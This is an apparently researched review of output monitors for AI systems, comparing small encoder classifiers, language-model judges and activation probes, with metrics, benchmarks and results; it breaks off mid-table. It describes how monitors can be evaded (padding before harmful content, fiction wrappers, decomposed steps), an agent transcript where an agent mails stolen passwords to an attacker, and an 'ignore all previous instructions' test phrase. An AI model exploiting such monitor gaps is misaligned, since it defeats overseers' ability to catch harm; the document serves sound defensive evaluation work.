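# Small Classifiers, Language-Model Judges and Activation Probes as Monitors of AI Output

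## What an output monitor does and how it is scored

An output monitor is an automatic system that watches a deployed AI model and flags or blocks harmful exchanges with its users. Developers add one because training a language model to refuse harmful requests is unreliable, and users keep finding wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get past it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as two layers, the model's own safety training and then a separate classifier that reads the traffic and can stop it. The second layer may be a small text classifier, another language model, or a probe attached to the watched model's internal computations. The choice depends on how much harm each one catches, how many harmless exchanges it interrupts and how much it costs to run. The scores in common use are a poor measure of how often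 a monitor interrupts harmless exchanges.

### Where the monitor sits

A monitor can check the prompt before the model answers. Blocking a prompt avoids generating a response, but the prompt alone doesn't show whether the model would have refused anyway. A monitor can also check the finished response, which shows what the model actually produced, but the user has to wait for the check. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) treats these as separate tasks because users mostly ask for information and models mostly supply it. The monitor, built at Meta, handles both tasks with only a change in the wording of its instruction.

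A monitor that judges the prompt and the response together is called an exchange classifier. The reply "about two grams" is harmless or dangerous depending on the question. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also argues for judging the whole exchange, because an answer can defuse a harmful question that a filter on prompts alone would have rejected. How much the extra context helps depends on what the labels describe. In *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a small encoder trained to detect toxic user requests reached an F1 score (defined below) of 72.1 from the prompt alone, 63.3 from the response alone and 72.6 from both. The 0.5-point gain from adding the response to the prompt was within the noise, but the labels described the prompts, so the responses were only indirect evidence.

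The last option is to score a response while the model is still generating it, so that the system can cut it off. Timing matters most for agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email. In one transcript from Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, an agent drafts a password-stealing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 71 is too late to prevent anything, and a flag at message 1 would halt still-innocent work. Pramod and colleagues therefore credit a monitor only if its first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. On attacks in which the user splits a harmful goal into innocuous steps, all their monitors did poorly by this standard, even the ones that looked strong when a flag anywhere in the transcript counted.

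### Three kinds of monitor

An encoder classifier is a small model, usually under 500 million parameters, that reads a whole text in one pass and returns a score for each label. Na (2026) trained and released a typical one, the 395-million-parameter LeanGuard, in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*. LeanGuard processes each token (a word or piece of a word) in the context of all the tokens before and after it. It then condenses the result into a single list of numbers, which three small output layers use to decide whether the request was harmful, whether the monitored model complied, and whether the response was harmful. Such a monitor needs access only to the text, but training it requires labelled examples. Because its labels are fixed, a new policy generally requires new examples and retraining.

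A generative monitor is a language model that writes its verdict. It can be a guard model, which developers have fine-tuned for the job, or a prompted judge, which is a general-purpose model without that fine-tuning. Llama Guard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters, receives a numbered list of harm categories, an instruction to assess either the user or the model, the conversation, and a description of the output format. It answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories violated. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a prompted judge. They appended each user's text to a fixed detection prompt, sent it to a Gemini model and parsed the reply. Both forms need only text, so an outside company can run them on any model's traffic. An operator can try out a new policy by editing the prompt. To get a graded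 score as well, the operator must also be able to read the probability that the monitor gave to the first word of its verdict, which is how *TWGuard* (2026) obtains its scores.

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input instead of text. Activations are the lists of numbers the model computes for each token at each layer. In the simplest design, the probe multiplies each token's activation by a set of learned weights, averages the results over the passage and flags the passage if the average exceeds a threshold. The monitored model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. However, only the developer or someone running a model with public weights can see the activations, and a probe trained on one model's activations cannot simply be used on another's.

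### Two meanings of "generative"

Statisticians used the word "generative" in a different sense long before language models wrote verdicts. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compares the two types of classifier in its title. A generative classifier learns the joint probability p(x, y) of a text x and its label y. In effect, it learns what harmful and harmless texts look like and how common each is, then uses Bayes' rule to find the label that best accounts for a given text. A discriminative classifier learns only p(y | x), the probability of the label given the text. Ng and Jordan compared a standard method of each type and showed that the discriminative one has the lower error when data are plentiful, but the generative one can approach its own, higher error with far fewer examples. The number of examples the generative method needs grows with the logarithm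 of the number of input features, while the number the discriminative method needs grows in proportion to the number of features.

A guard model is generative only in that it generates text. It gives its verdict after reading the text, so it computes the probability of "unsafe" given that text, p(y | x). The logarithm of the joint probability is log p(x) + log p(y | x). When Na trained guard models to compare with LeanGuard, the training loss counted only errors on the output tokens, which removed the log p(x) term.

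Language models can also serve as generative classifiers in the old sense. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, placed the label before the text, measured how probable the text was under each label, and chose the label that made it most probable. This takes one pass per label, whereas placing the label after the text takes one pass in total. Because of this distinction, Ng and Jordan's result gives no reason to expect a guard model to need fewer labelled examples than an encoder classifier. If a guard model does need fewer, its far larger pretraining is the more likely explanation.

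### Recall, false alarms and the scores built from them

Every score in this field starts from four counts. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless exchanges, and a monitor produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 900 (true positives) | 100 (false negatives) |
| **Harmless** | 10 (false positives) | 990 (true negatives) |

Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the monitor flags, here 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags, here 1%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 98.9% (900 of 910). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), which comes to 94.2%. It is low if either precision or recall is low, so a low F1 can mean that the monitor misses most harmful exchanges or that most of its flags are wrong. Lin and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation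 service caught only 11.7% of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat, though 84.3% of its flags were right, giving an F1 of 20.6%. HateBERT, an encoder trained on abusive social-media posts, caught 77.3% of them, but only 6.3% of its flags were right, giving an F1 of 11.6%.

Most monitors return a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which an output is flagged. The threshold fixes the operating point, which is a particular recall with a particular false-positive rate. A prompted judge that returns only a word has no threshold to adjust, so it has a single operating point. Calibration is the agreement between a monitor's stated probabilities and how often it is right. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) distinguishes this property from the operating point.

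AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a monitor's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful exchange gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A monitor with a high AUROC can still be useless. For example, a monitor that gives its highest scores to 2% of the harmless exchanges, but ranks every harmful exchange above the other 98%, has an AUROC of 0.98. An operator who can tolerate a false-positive rate of only 1% will catch nothing with it, because every exchange flagged within that limit is harmless. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) warns about averages of this sort for the same reason, and *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports recall at fixed false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% alongside AUROC.

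### What happens when harm is rare

Recall and the false-positive rate are each computed within one class, so they do not change with the mix of traffic as long as the harmful and harmless exchanges themselves stay the same in kind. Precision does change. If π is the base rate, the share of exchanges that are harmful, then

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate).

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) and *PreAct-Bench* (2026) use this formula to restate test results at realistic base rates. *PreAct-Bench* calls the problem by its old name, the base-rate fallacy.

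If a service handles a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, a monitor with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% will flag 90 harmful exchanges and about 1,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore about 8%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the figure in the table above, there are about 10,000 false alarms and precision falls to 0.9%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm in 11,000 harmless exchanges.

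F1 on a balanced test set barely reflects this. With 1,000 harmless examples, cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% removes nine false positives and raises F1 from 94.2% to 94.7%. In the service, the same cut prevents about 9,000 false alarms. Raising recall from 90% to 92% instead would bring F1 to 95.3%, so a developer who tunes a monitor for balanced F1 will prefer two more points of recall to a tenfold reduction in false alarms. AUROC also fails to show how many alarms are false. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of benign interactions. Its precision is 47.6% when one interaction in a hundred is an attack and 8.3% when one in a thousand is, but its AUROC is the same in both cases.

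Pramod and colleagues drop F1 for this reason and report recall with the false-positive rate capped at 10%. This cap is loose, since it would allow 100,000 false alarms in the example above. Kramár and colleagues choose a threshold by minimising a weighted error. They give the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate on attacks, because real attacks are very rare. They give false alarms on legitimate cybersecurity questions, which closely resemble attacks, less weight than misses.

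The example assumes very rare harm, but some harm is more common. Lin and colleagues sampled real prompts to a public chatbot demonstration in spring 2023 and found 7.1% of them toxic. At that base rate, 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate give a precision of 87%. At the same recall and false-positive rate, precision is lowest for monitors of uncommon, severe misuse. A precision of 8% is hard to defend if each flag blocks a user, but workable if each flag only sends the exchange to a second monitor that takes more resources to run. Base rates are seldom known exactly, and *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* sensibly recommends stating precision over a range of them.

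### The public test sets

Published comparisons rely on a small group of test sets, which label different things. Na sorts them by task into prompt harm, response harm and refusal. Refusal needs its own label because a harm label doesn't show whether the model refused. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *WildGuard* that if a user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), a correct answer and a needless refusal are both harmless. The table gives the test set sizes they used, except for the original XSTest prompts.

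| Test set | What the labels describe | Harmless / harmful items |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | Prompt harm, response harm and refusal | 946 / 810 prompts; 1,467 / 299 responses |
| ToxicChat | Prompt harm, with a separate label for jailbreaks | 2,491 / 362 |
| HarmBench, prompts | Prompt harm | 0 / 239 |
| HarmBench, responses | Response harm | 329 / 273 |
| BeaverTails | Harm of a question and answer taken together | 1,288 / 1,733 |
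| XSTest | Safe prompts that look dangerous, a test of over-caution | 250 safe prompts |
| XSTest-Resp | Response harm and refusal, for replies to XSTest prompts | 446 replies for harm, 449 for refusal |

Harmful items are far more common in these benchmarks than in the service described above, and their proportion alone can make a score meaningless. The HarmBench prompts are all harmful, so a monitor that flagged everything would earn a perfect F1. For XSTest-Resp, the text of *WildGuard* reports 368 harmful replies and 78 harmless ones, but a table in the same paper reverses the two numbers. Flagging everything would earn an F1 of 90% on the first count and 30% on the second.

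The texts also come from different sources. ToxicChat's prompts came from real users. WildGuardTest's prompts are synthetic, and nearly half are adversarial, meaning that a program rewrote a plain request using jailbreak tactics collected from real conversations. BeaverTails pairs deliberately provocative questions with answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023 whose replies may be very different from a current system's.

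People also disagree about what counts as harmful. On WildGuardTest, Rao and colleagues measured agreement between annotators at 0.55 for prompt harm, 0.50 for response harm and 0.72 for refusal, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They chose the labels by majority vote and then rechecked them, but a gap of a point or two between monitors on such data may still reflect the different interpretations of "harmful" that the monitors learned.

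The size of a test set also limits how low a false-positive rate it can measure. One false flag among XSTest's 250 safe prompts is a rate of 0.4%. ToxicChat has 2,491 harmless items, more than any other set in the table, but a monitor that flagged none of them could still, at 95% confidence, have a true rate of up to 0.12% on prompts of the same kind. At that rate, the service with a million exchanges would have about 1,200 false alarms.

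## The case for small encoder classifiers

People who favour encoder classifiers argue that moderation is a labelling task with a few fixed questions, such as whether a request is harmful or whether the model complied, and that the evidence is usually in the text. Na contrasts this with mathematics and symbolic puzzles, where earlier research found that writing out intermediate steps (chain-of-thought reasoning) helps most. If labelling doesn't require such steps, one pass over the text and a simple output layer should be enough, using about a hundredth of the computation that Na estimates for a guard model that reasons first.

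### From text to verdict

LeanGuard starts from ModernBERT-large, an encoder released in 2024. Each layer of an encoder updates a token's activations, the numbers that represent it, through attention, which lets them draw on the tokens on both sides. In a decoder, the type of network behind chatbots, a token can draw only on the tokens before it. In "how do I kill a Python process", an encoder's representation of "kill" reflects the whole sentence. A decoder computes that representation without "Python process", the words that make "kill" harmless, although its representations of later tokens can still combine "kill" with those words.

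LeanGuard condenses the output of its last layer into a single list of 1,024 numbers, h. Each of its three output layers, called heads, multiplies h by its own weights to score two possible answers and picks the one with the higher score. The heads hold only about 6,000 of the model's 395 million parameters, so nearly all the computation goes into producing h.

In training, each pair of scores becomes a pair of probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss for a head is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. LeanGuard's loss is the sum over the three heads:

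L = −log p(request label) − log p(compliance label) − log p(response label).

If the correct answers received probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the loss would be 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.69 = 1.02, mostly from the third answer. Training adjusts all the weights in the encoder and the heads to reduce this sum.

### The same model with and without reasoning

Na's main comparison was with GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Its public training set has 127,465 examples, each with the correct labels and a written chain of reasoning. Na could therefore train the same model either to produce the reasoning and then the verdict, or to produce the verdict alone, while keeping the data, optimiser and training schedule the same. Na ran each setting three times with different random seeds and tested the resulting models on 13 public test sets. The scores below are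 the plain mean of the F1 scores for prompt harm, response harm and refusal.

| Model | Parameters | Reasoning, then verdict | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (decoder) | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base (encoder and decoder) | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large (encoder, LeanGuard) | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

The 0.07-point difference on Llama is far smaller than the variation between seeds, which reached 0.4 points. Reasoning lowered T5's score by seven points, but Na gives this result less weight because T5's errors may build up as it generates longer text. The released GuardReasoner models, which had an additional training stage, scored 82.05 with about 1 billion parameters and 82.50 with 3 billion. LeanGuard equalled or beat the smaller one on 9 of the 13 test sets but scored lower on others, including HarmBench responses (81.6 against 84.5).

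Na also tested whether the reasoning influenced the verdict. When GuardReasoner regenerated its reasoning several times for the same input, the majority verdict differed from the original on only 5.08% of inputs. A linear probe trained on the model's activations at the moment of the verdict gave much the same answer when Na applied it near the start of the reasoning. Na concludes that the model has largely decided before it reasons. The resampling result is limited evidence on its own, because a model that reasoned reliably would also reach the same verdict each time. The comparison on Llama is more direct, because it removed the reasoning and performance did not drop.

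A later experiment suggests a possible limit to this finding. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) tested guards that handle images as well as text. At 2 billion parameters, ResponseGuard is too large to count as a small encoder classifier, but like one it returns a score in a single pass without generating text. It scored 77.31 on response harm, against 76.56 for a 3-billion-parameter guard that reasons. On prompt harm it scored 75.91 against 78.71. Most of that deficit came from image-only prompts, which Na attributes to weak image perception. The two guards have different base models, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning as the Llama experiment did.

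Finally, Na tested the effect of mislabelled training data by flipping a random share of the labels and retraining. LeanGuard fell from 83.04 with clean labels (a single run) to 82.16 with 10% of them flipped and 80.56 with 30%. T5, trained on verdicts alone, fell from 80.02 to 75.43. LeanGuard therefore tolerates random errors well, but Na didn't train a reasoning guard on the corrupted labels, so the test doesn't show that encoders tolerate them better than guard models do.

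LeanGuard caught more harm than GuardReasoner at a 1% false-positive rate. Na claims only that a small encoder is sufficient on the standard tests, and suggests that either moderation doesn't need reasoning or the current benchmarks are too easy for reasoning to help. Na expects reasoning to help with policies that take several steps to apply, combine rules or require looking something up. A written rationale can also be useful for an audit, even if it never changes a verdict.

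### How much the architecture matters

LeanGuard's lead of about 1.5 points over the Llama model doesn't show that encoders are better classifiers than decoders, because the two models also differ in size and, as Na notes, ModernBERT's pretraining is newer. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) removed these differences by building the Ettin suite, which pairs encoders and decoders of equal size, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on the same data with the same recipe. Within each pair, the only differences are that the encoder attends in both directions and learns to fill in hidden words, while the decoder attends only backwards and learns to predict the next word.

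On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, an encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2 and a decoder with 400 million scored 88.2. The 400-million-parameter encoder also beat the 1-billion-parameter decoder. Decoders did better on average on generative tasks. Training a decoder to predict hidden words for a further 50 billion tokens did not close the gap on MNLI. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025), a similar controlled study, favoured training models to predict the next word first and hidden words afterwards. Weller and colleagues attribute the disagreement to that study's shorter pretraining, of 100 billion tokens.

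In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained the 400-million-parameter Ettin encoder and decoder on the same 29,095 prompts to label prompts as safe or unsafe, and repeated each main setting with 15 seeds. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful prompts flagged and the share of harmless prompts passed. With all weights trained and a classification head on each model, the encoder scored 84.6% and the decoder 80.8%. The decoder's score rose only to 81.3% when it wrote its verdict as a word instead. This is the best evidence that the encoder architecture itself helps with moderation, though it covers one dataset and one model size, and the team didn't search for the decoder's best learning rate.

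Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Alderete and colleagues found that, at the usual learning rates, LoRA lowered both architectures' scores by two to three points when the training target was the label alone. Na trained all of LeanGuard's weights but used LoRA for the heavier decoder settings, so the training method may explain part of LeanGuard's lead.

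Reasons were useful in training, too. When Alderete and colleagues taught the LoRA decoder to add a one-sentence reason after its verdict, its accuracy rose from 78.7% to 82.7%. The model wrote the verdict first, so the reason could not influence it. A fixed sentence of the same length brought no gain, and reasons taken from other prompts with the same label produced 60% of the gain. Part of the gain may come from a poorly tuned baseline, since the decoder trained on verdicts alone improved by 1.7 points when the team halved its learning rate. Na's finding therefore applies to reasoning written before the verdict, and explanations may still be better training material than labels alone. An operator could train a guard model this way and, in use, stop it after the first word, though the decoder trained this way still scored about two points below the encoder.

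### Putting the labels in the input

LeanGuard's questions are built into its three heads, whereas *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) puts them in the input. The model, a 0.3-billion-parameter encoder from Fastino Labs, receives a schema followed by the text to judge. The schema names each task and lists its possible labels, with a special marker token before each label. Because the encoder attends in both directions, each marker's representation reflects its label, the other labels and the text. The same small network turns every marker's representation into a score. For an either-or question, the model picks the label with the highest score. Where several labels can apply, it gives each one its own probability and selects those that reach 0.5.

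One pass of GLiGuard can return a safe or unsafe verdict, a refusal label, any of 14 harm categories and any of 11 jailbreak strategies. By default, GLiGuard treats a text as unsafe if either the safety task or the harm-category task flags it. This rule raised F1 by 3.2 points on HarmBench, where every prompt is harmful and extra flags can only help. It lowered F1 by 4.0 points on OpenAI's moderation test, which also contains harmless prompts. Average F1 rose from 87.0 to 87.7 across the five prompt tests and stayed at 82.7 across the four response tests.

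Zaratiana and colleagues compared these averages with six guard models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. The best scored 89.4 on prompts and 84.1 on responses. The response comparison depends heavily on one test set, SafeRLHF, where GLiGuard scored 84.5 and no guard model exceeded 70.5. This lead may come from a difference in scoring. The team describes all its results as macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless items. But its scores for WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard model, are identical to Na's on all eight test sets they share, and Na's table gives F1 for the harmful class alone.

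*GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a different family of encoders, also shortened to GLiGuard. Both projects adapted GLiNER2, an earlier encoder that takes its labels as input. GLiNER Guard classifies safety and finds personal data, such as names and addresses, in a single pass. One of its three versions encodes the labels separately from the text, so an operator with a stable policy can compute the label representations once and reuse them. The most accurate version, Omni, has 209 million parameters and averaged 76.9 F1 over five safety tests, against 80.9 for WildGuard and 86.4 for YuFeng-XGuard, an 8-billion-parameter guard model. The gap to YuFeng-XGuard was widest on multilingual responses, where Omni scored 58.9 and YuFeng-XGuard scored 79.2.

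A third family, Opir, uses the same general approach with a taxonomy of 996 labels. Its developers, Stepanov and Smechov (2026), tested 11 monitors on 12 safety tasks, using the same evaluation program and macro F1 for all of them. The table shows seven of the monitors.

| Monitor | Type | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | Guard model, 8 billion | 80.6 |
| Opir-multitask-large | Encoder | 80.5 |
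| PolyGuard-Qwen | Guard model, 7 billion | 79.0 |
| WildGuard | Guard model, 7 billion | 76.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | Guard model, 8 billion | 74.6 |
| GLiGuard | Encoder, 0.3 billion | 69.1 |
| GLiNER Guard Omni | Encoder, 209 million | 67.1 |

On SafeRLHF responses, GLiGuard scored 74.8 in this comparison and WildGuard 92.0, reversing the order that GLiGuard's developers reported. However, Stepanov and Smechov developed Opir, one of the models compared, and tests that resemble its training data raise its average considerably. That data included parts of the WildGuard and Aegis 2.0 training sets. Opir-multitask-large scored 97.9 on WildGuard's prompts, where no guard model exceeded 91.0, but only 60.8 on OpenAI's moderation test, where Nemotron reached 76.8. A small encoder can match large guard models on text similar to its training data, but the published averages don't establish that it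 does so in general.

### Fixed labels, short windows and borrowed judgments

The usual objection to encoders is that they must be retrained whenever the policy changes. Na argues that retraining takes little data, and reports that LeanGuard still reached 81.43 with a quarter of the training set. But that quarter is about 32,000 labelled examples, and an operator who has just written a new rule has no labelled examples for it.

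Putting labels in the input should solve this problem, since the operator can type a new label into the schema, but only if the encoder can use labels it never saw in training. Minko and colleagues tested their models on Banking77, where the task is to pick the purpose of a bank customer's message from 77 options. Their two compact versions got 8% and 1% right, while guessing would get about 1.3%. Omni, which they built from a trained GLiNER2 model instead of starting from scratch, got 59%. GLiNER2 itself got 70%, so safety training had evidently made Omni less flexible. Encoders might do better with a new harm category, since banking messages are far from moderation, but Zaratiana and colleagues leave tests of other moderation schemas to future work. A short label also can't include the exceptions and definitions in a written policy.

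Input length is a less fundamental limit. With a window of only 512 tokens, LeanGuard matched the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, but Na points out that most public benchmarks use short texts or put the decisive content early. Minko and colleagues trained GLiNER Guard on at most 384 tokens. In deployment, a prompt and its response share the window, so a monitor with a short window may never process the end of a long answer, and an attacker could put harmless padding before the harmful content. Newer encoders can take much longer inputs, such as Ettin, which Weller and colleagues trained on texts of up to 8,000 tokens. An operator can score anything longer in pieces, but may miss harm that is apparent only when the pieces are read together.

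Many encoders also learn from the judgments of larger models. GPT-4.1 supplied GLiGuard's harm-category and jailbreak labels, while people supplied its safe and unsafe labels. For Opir, language models wrote many of the training prompts and a panel of three others checked them. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) trained an Ettin encoder on the majority vote of seven safety judges. This approach still relies on large models, but uses them once, before deployment, instead of on every exchange. The encoder can also inherit their mistakes. Na's noise test offers limited reassurance, because random errors tend to cancel out. If the labelling model consistently misjudges medical questions, the encoder will learn to do the same, and a test set labelled by that model won't reveal the problem.

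The most serious evidence against small encoders comes from prompts unlike those in their training data. Alderete and colleagues compared their trained models with Ministral 3 8B, a general-purpose model that they prompted for a verdict. On test prompts from the same source as the training data, the fully trained encoder scored 84.6% and Ministral scored 76.8%. On WildJailbreak, a set of synthetic prompts that includes disguised attacks, the encoder scored 69.6% and Ministral 77.7%. The encoder also flagged 27.1% of the prompts in OR-Bench, which are harmless but look harmful, while Ministral flagged 2.6%. Raising the encoder's threshold would not have fixed this, because it also ranked the prompts less accurately than Ministral did.

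One reason may be that GLiGuard relies too much on individual words and phrases, which would explain errors that Zaratiana and colleagues found. It flagged the question "Like a gun?" as violence, and it flagged a request for marketing help that opened with an instruction to ignore all previous instructions. It also missed harmful requests wrapped in long fictional stories.

The encoder architecture may not be the cause of the poor results. The matched Ettin decoder, when trained on labels alone, did worse than the encoder on both WildJailbreak and OR-Bench. Ministral is about twenty times larger than the encoder, comes from a different model family and may have seen the test prompts during pretraining. Also, 59.1% of the training examples were labelled unsafe, partly because one file repeated 3,363 unsafe prompts.

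## The case for language models as judges

A language model can take a written policy as input, including its definitions and exceptions, and apply a revised version to the next exchange, whereas an encoder classifier learns its rules from labelled examples. This is the main argument of OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced two public models built to work this way. OpenAI recommends them for new or changing harms, subjects too nuanced for small classifiers, risks with few labelled examples, and cases where a well-explained label matters more than speed. Proponents also expect language models to assess intent over a long conversation and give a rationale that a person can audit.

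### How a verdict becomes a score

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Llama Guard's verdict opens with "safe" or "unsafe", each a single token, so Inan and colleagues could use the probability of that token as the monitor's score. Pramod and colleagues scored Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter successor from 2025, with the formula

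score = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe)).

If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.60 and "safe" 0.30, with the rest spread over other tokens, the score is 0.67. The operator can then choose a threshold, as with any classifier. To get a score for one kind of harm, the operator lists only that category in the prompt and runs the model again.

This is harder for a guard that reasons before its verdict. If x is the exchange and r is a chain of reasoning, the probability that the guard will answer "unsafe" is

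P(unsafe | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(unsafe | x, r),

summed over every chain the guard might write. A single run produces one chain and gives only the last factor for that chain. If the chain ends by calling the request harmful, "unsafe" will get a probability near 1, even if the guard could easily have written a chain that pointed the other way. Averaging several runs gives a better estimate but multiplies the cost.

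A prompted judge can also state its score in words. Pramod and colleagues asked for two or three sentences of reasoning and a rating from 1 to 10 in their three main prompts, and for a probability between 0 and 1 in most of the others. They averaged five answers for the models they ran themselves. Stated scores work when the operator can't see token probabilities, but they tend to bunch at the top of the scale. If a judge gives 20% of harmless transcripts a 10, any threshold that flags anything will have a false-positive rate of at least 20%. In one test, four prompts that included worked examples resulted in top scores for between 10% and 31% of harmless transcripts, so none of them could meet the benchmark's 10% cap.

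Parsing can also fail silently. When Pramod and colleagues ran one judge, Qwen3.6, with its default settings, it used its whole output allowance on preliminary reasoning and never produced a rating. Their software recorded the lowest score each time, so the AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.500, the level of random guessing.

### From fixed categories to written policies

Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard in 2023 on about 10,000 labelled prompts and responses covering six harm categories. To make the model use the category list in its prompt, they altered the list during training, sometimes removing categories that an example did not violate, and sometimes removing every category that it did violate and changing its label to "safe". Llama Guard matched or beat the moderation tools of the time on ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set when given each test's own categories with brief descriptions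 and no further training. This was early evidence that a guard model can apply a list it was not trained on, although the new categories covered much the same harms as the old ones.

Some later guard models kept fixed categories and relied on far more training data. Qwen (2025), the model team at Alibaba, trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million examples for use in up to 119 languages. It has eight harm categories, plus a jailbreak category that applies only to prompts, and does not support custom policies. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", it can return a third verdict, "controversial", for cases on which reasonable policies differ. An operator can treat this verdict as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). To find controversial examples for training, Qwen split the data in two and trained a stricter and a looser model on each half by changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair of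 models then labelled the other half, and Qwen marked the examples on which they disagreed as controversial.

The choice of mode has a large effect on the score. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on prompts from Aegis, a public safety test. On ToxicChat it scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose. A mismatch between the model's policy and the test's therefore lowered the score by about 15 points. Qwen's reported average of 90.0 on English prompts uses whichever mode did better on each test set. Using either mode throughout gives an average of about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen, an older guard model in the same comparison.

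A written policy could close such gaps by stating the rule directly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, receive a policy and a text, reason about how the policy applies to the text, and return a label. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), each model received several policies at once and got credit for a text only if it labeled the text correctly under every policy.

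| Model | Right under every policy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal monitor) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5-thinking (general-purpose) | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b (before safety fine-tuning) | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b (before safety fine-tuning) | 32.1% |

Fine-tuning for the task added 12 to 14 points. The scores look low partly because the test is strict. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a score of 46% would correspond to about 86% on each policy. But OpenAI doesn't say how many policies there were or whether the models had been trained on them, so the test doesn't establish how well the models apply an unfamiliar policy.

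Reading a policy brought no clear advantage on familiar harms. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 82.9 on OpenAI's moderation set and 79.3 on ToxicChat, while Qwen3Guard in loose mode scored 81.3 and 82.8. OpenAI also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate. The case for written policies is therefore strongest for rules that have no labelled examples yet, but these public tests provide little evidence about such rules.

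### Written and latent reasoning

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built the reasoning guard that Na compared with LeanGuard. They showed GPT-4o the correct labels and had it write the reasoning for the training set, an average of 3.6 steps per exchange. They then trained Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to produce the reasoning and the labels. In a second stage, they sampled several answers to each exchange and kept the exchanges that had both right and wrong answers. They trained the model to prefer the right answers, giving more weight to exchanges it got wrong more often.

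The 8-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner averaged an F1 of 81.1 on prompts, while GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning and WildGuard both averaged 78.0. Liu, Gao and colleagues argue that reasoning lets the guard go beyond fixed categories, and *RSafe* (2025) likewise predicts that it will help with emerging harms. The GuardReasoner results are weak support for this, because four of the training sources (WildGuard, Aegis, BeaverTails and ToxicChat) also supplied test sets. Na found that a 1-billion-parameter model did equally well without the reasoning, which also suggests that much of the gain came from the training data.

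*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced the written reasoning steps with latent reasoning, which takes place in the model's activations instead of in text. A language model normally turns its final activations into a token and takes that token as its next input. REALGUARD feeds the activations straight back in. After each update, the model computes the probability that its reasoning is finished. It stops when this probability passes a threshold, or at a fixed maximum number of updates, and then writes its labels. Training started from GuardReasoner and replaced the written reasoning in three stages, first for prompt harm, then refusal, then response harm. The 8-billion-parameter version needed 1.6 updates on average, compared with GuardReasoner's 269 tokens of reasoning, and was more than ten times faster.

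Liu, Li and colleagues also trained GuardReasoner further on written reasoning or on labels alone, to separate the effect of latent reasoning from that of extra training. The table shows the mean F1 over prompt harm, response harm and refusal.

| Further training | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent reasoning | 82.7 | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| Written reasoning | 82.0 | 82.8 | 83.6 |
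| Labels only | 81.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 |

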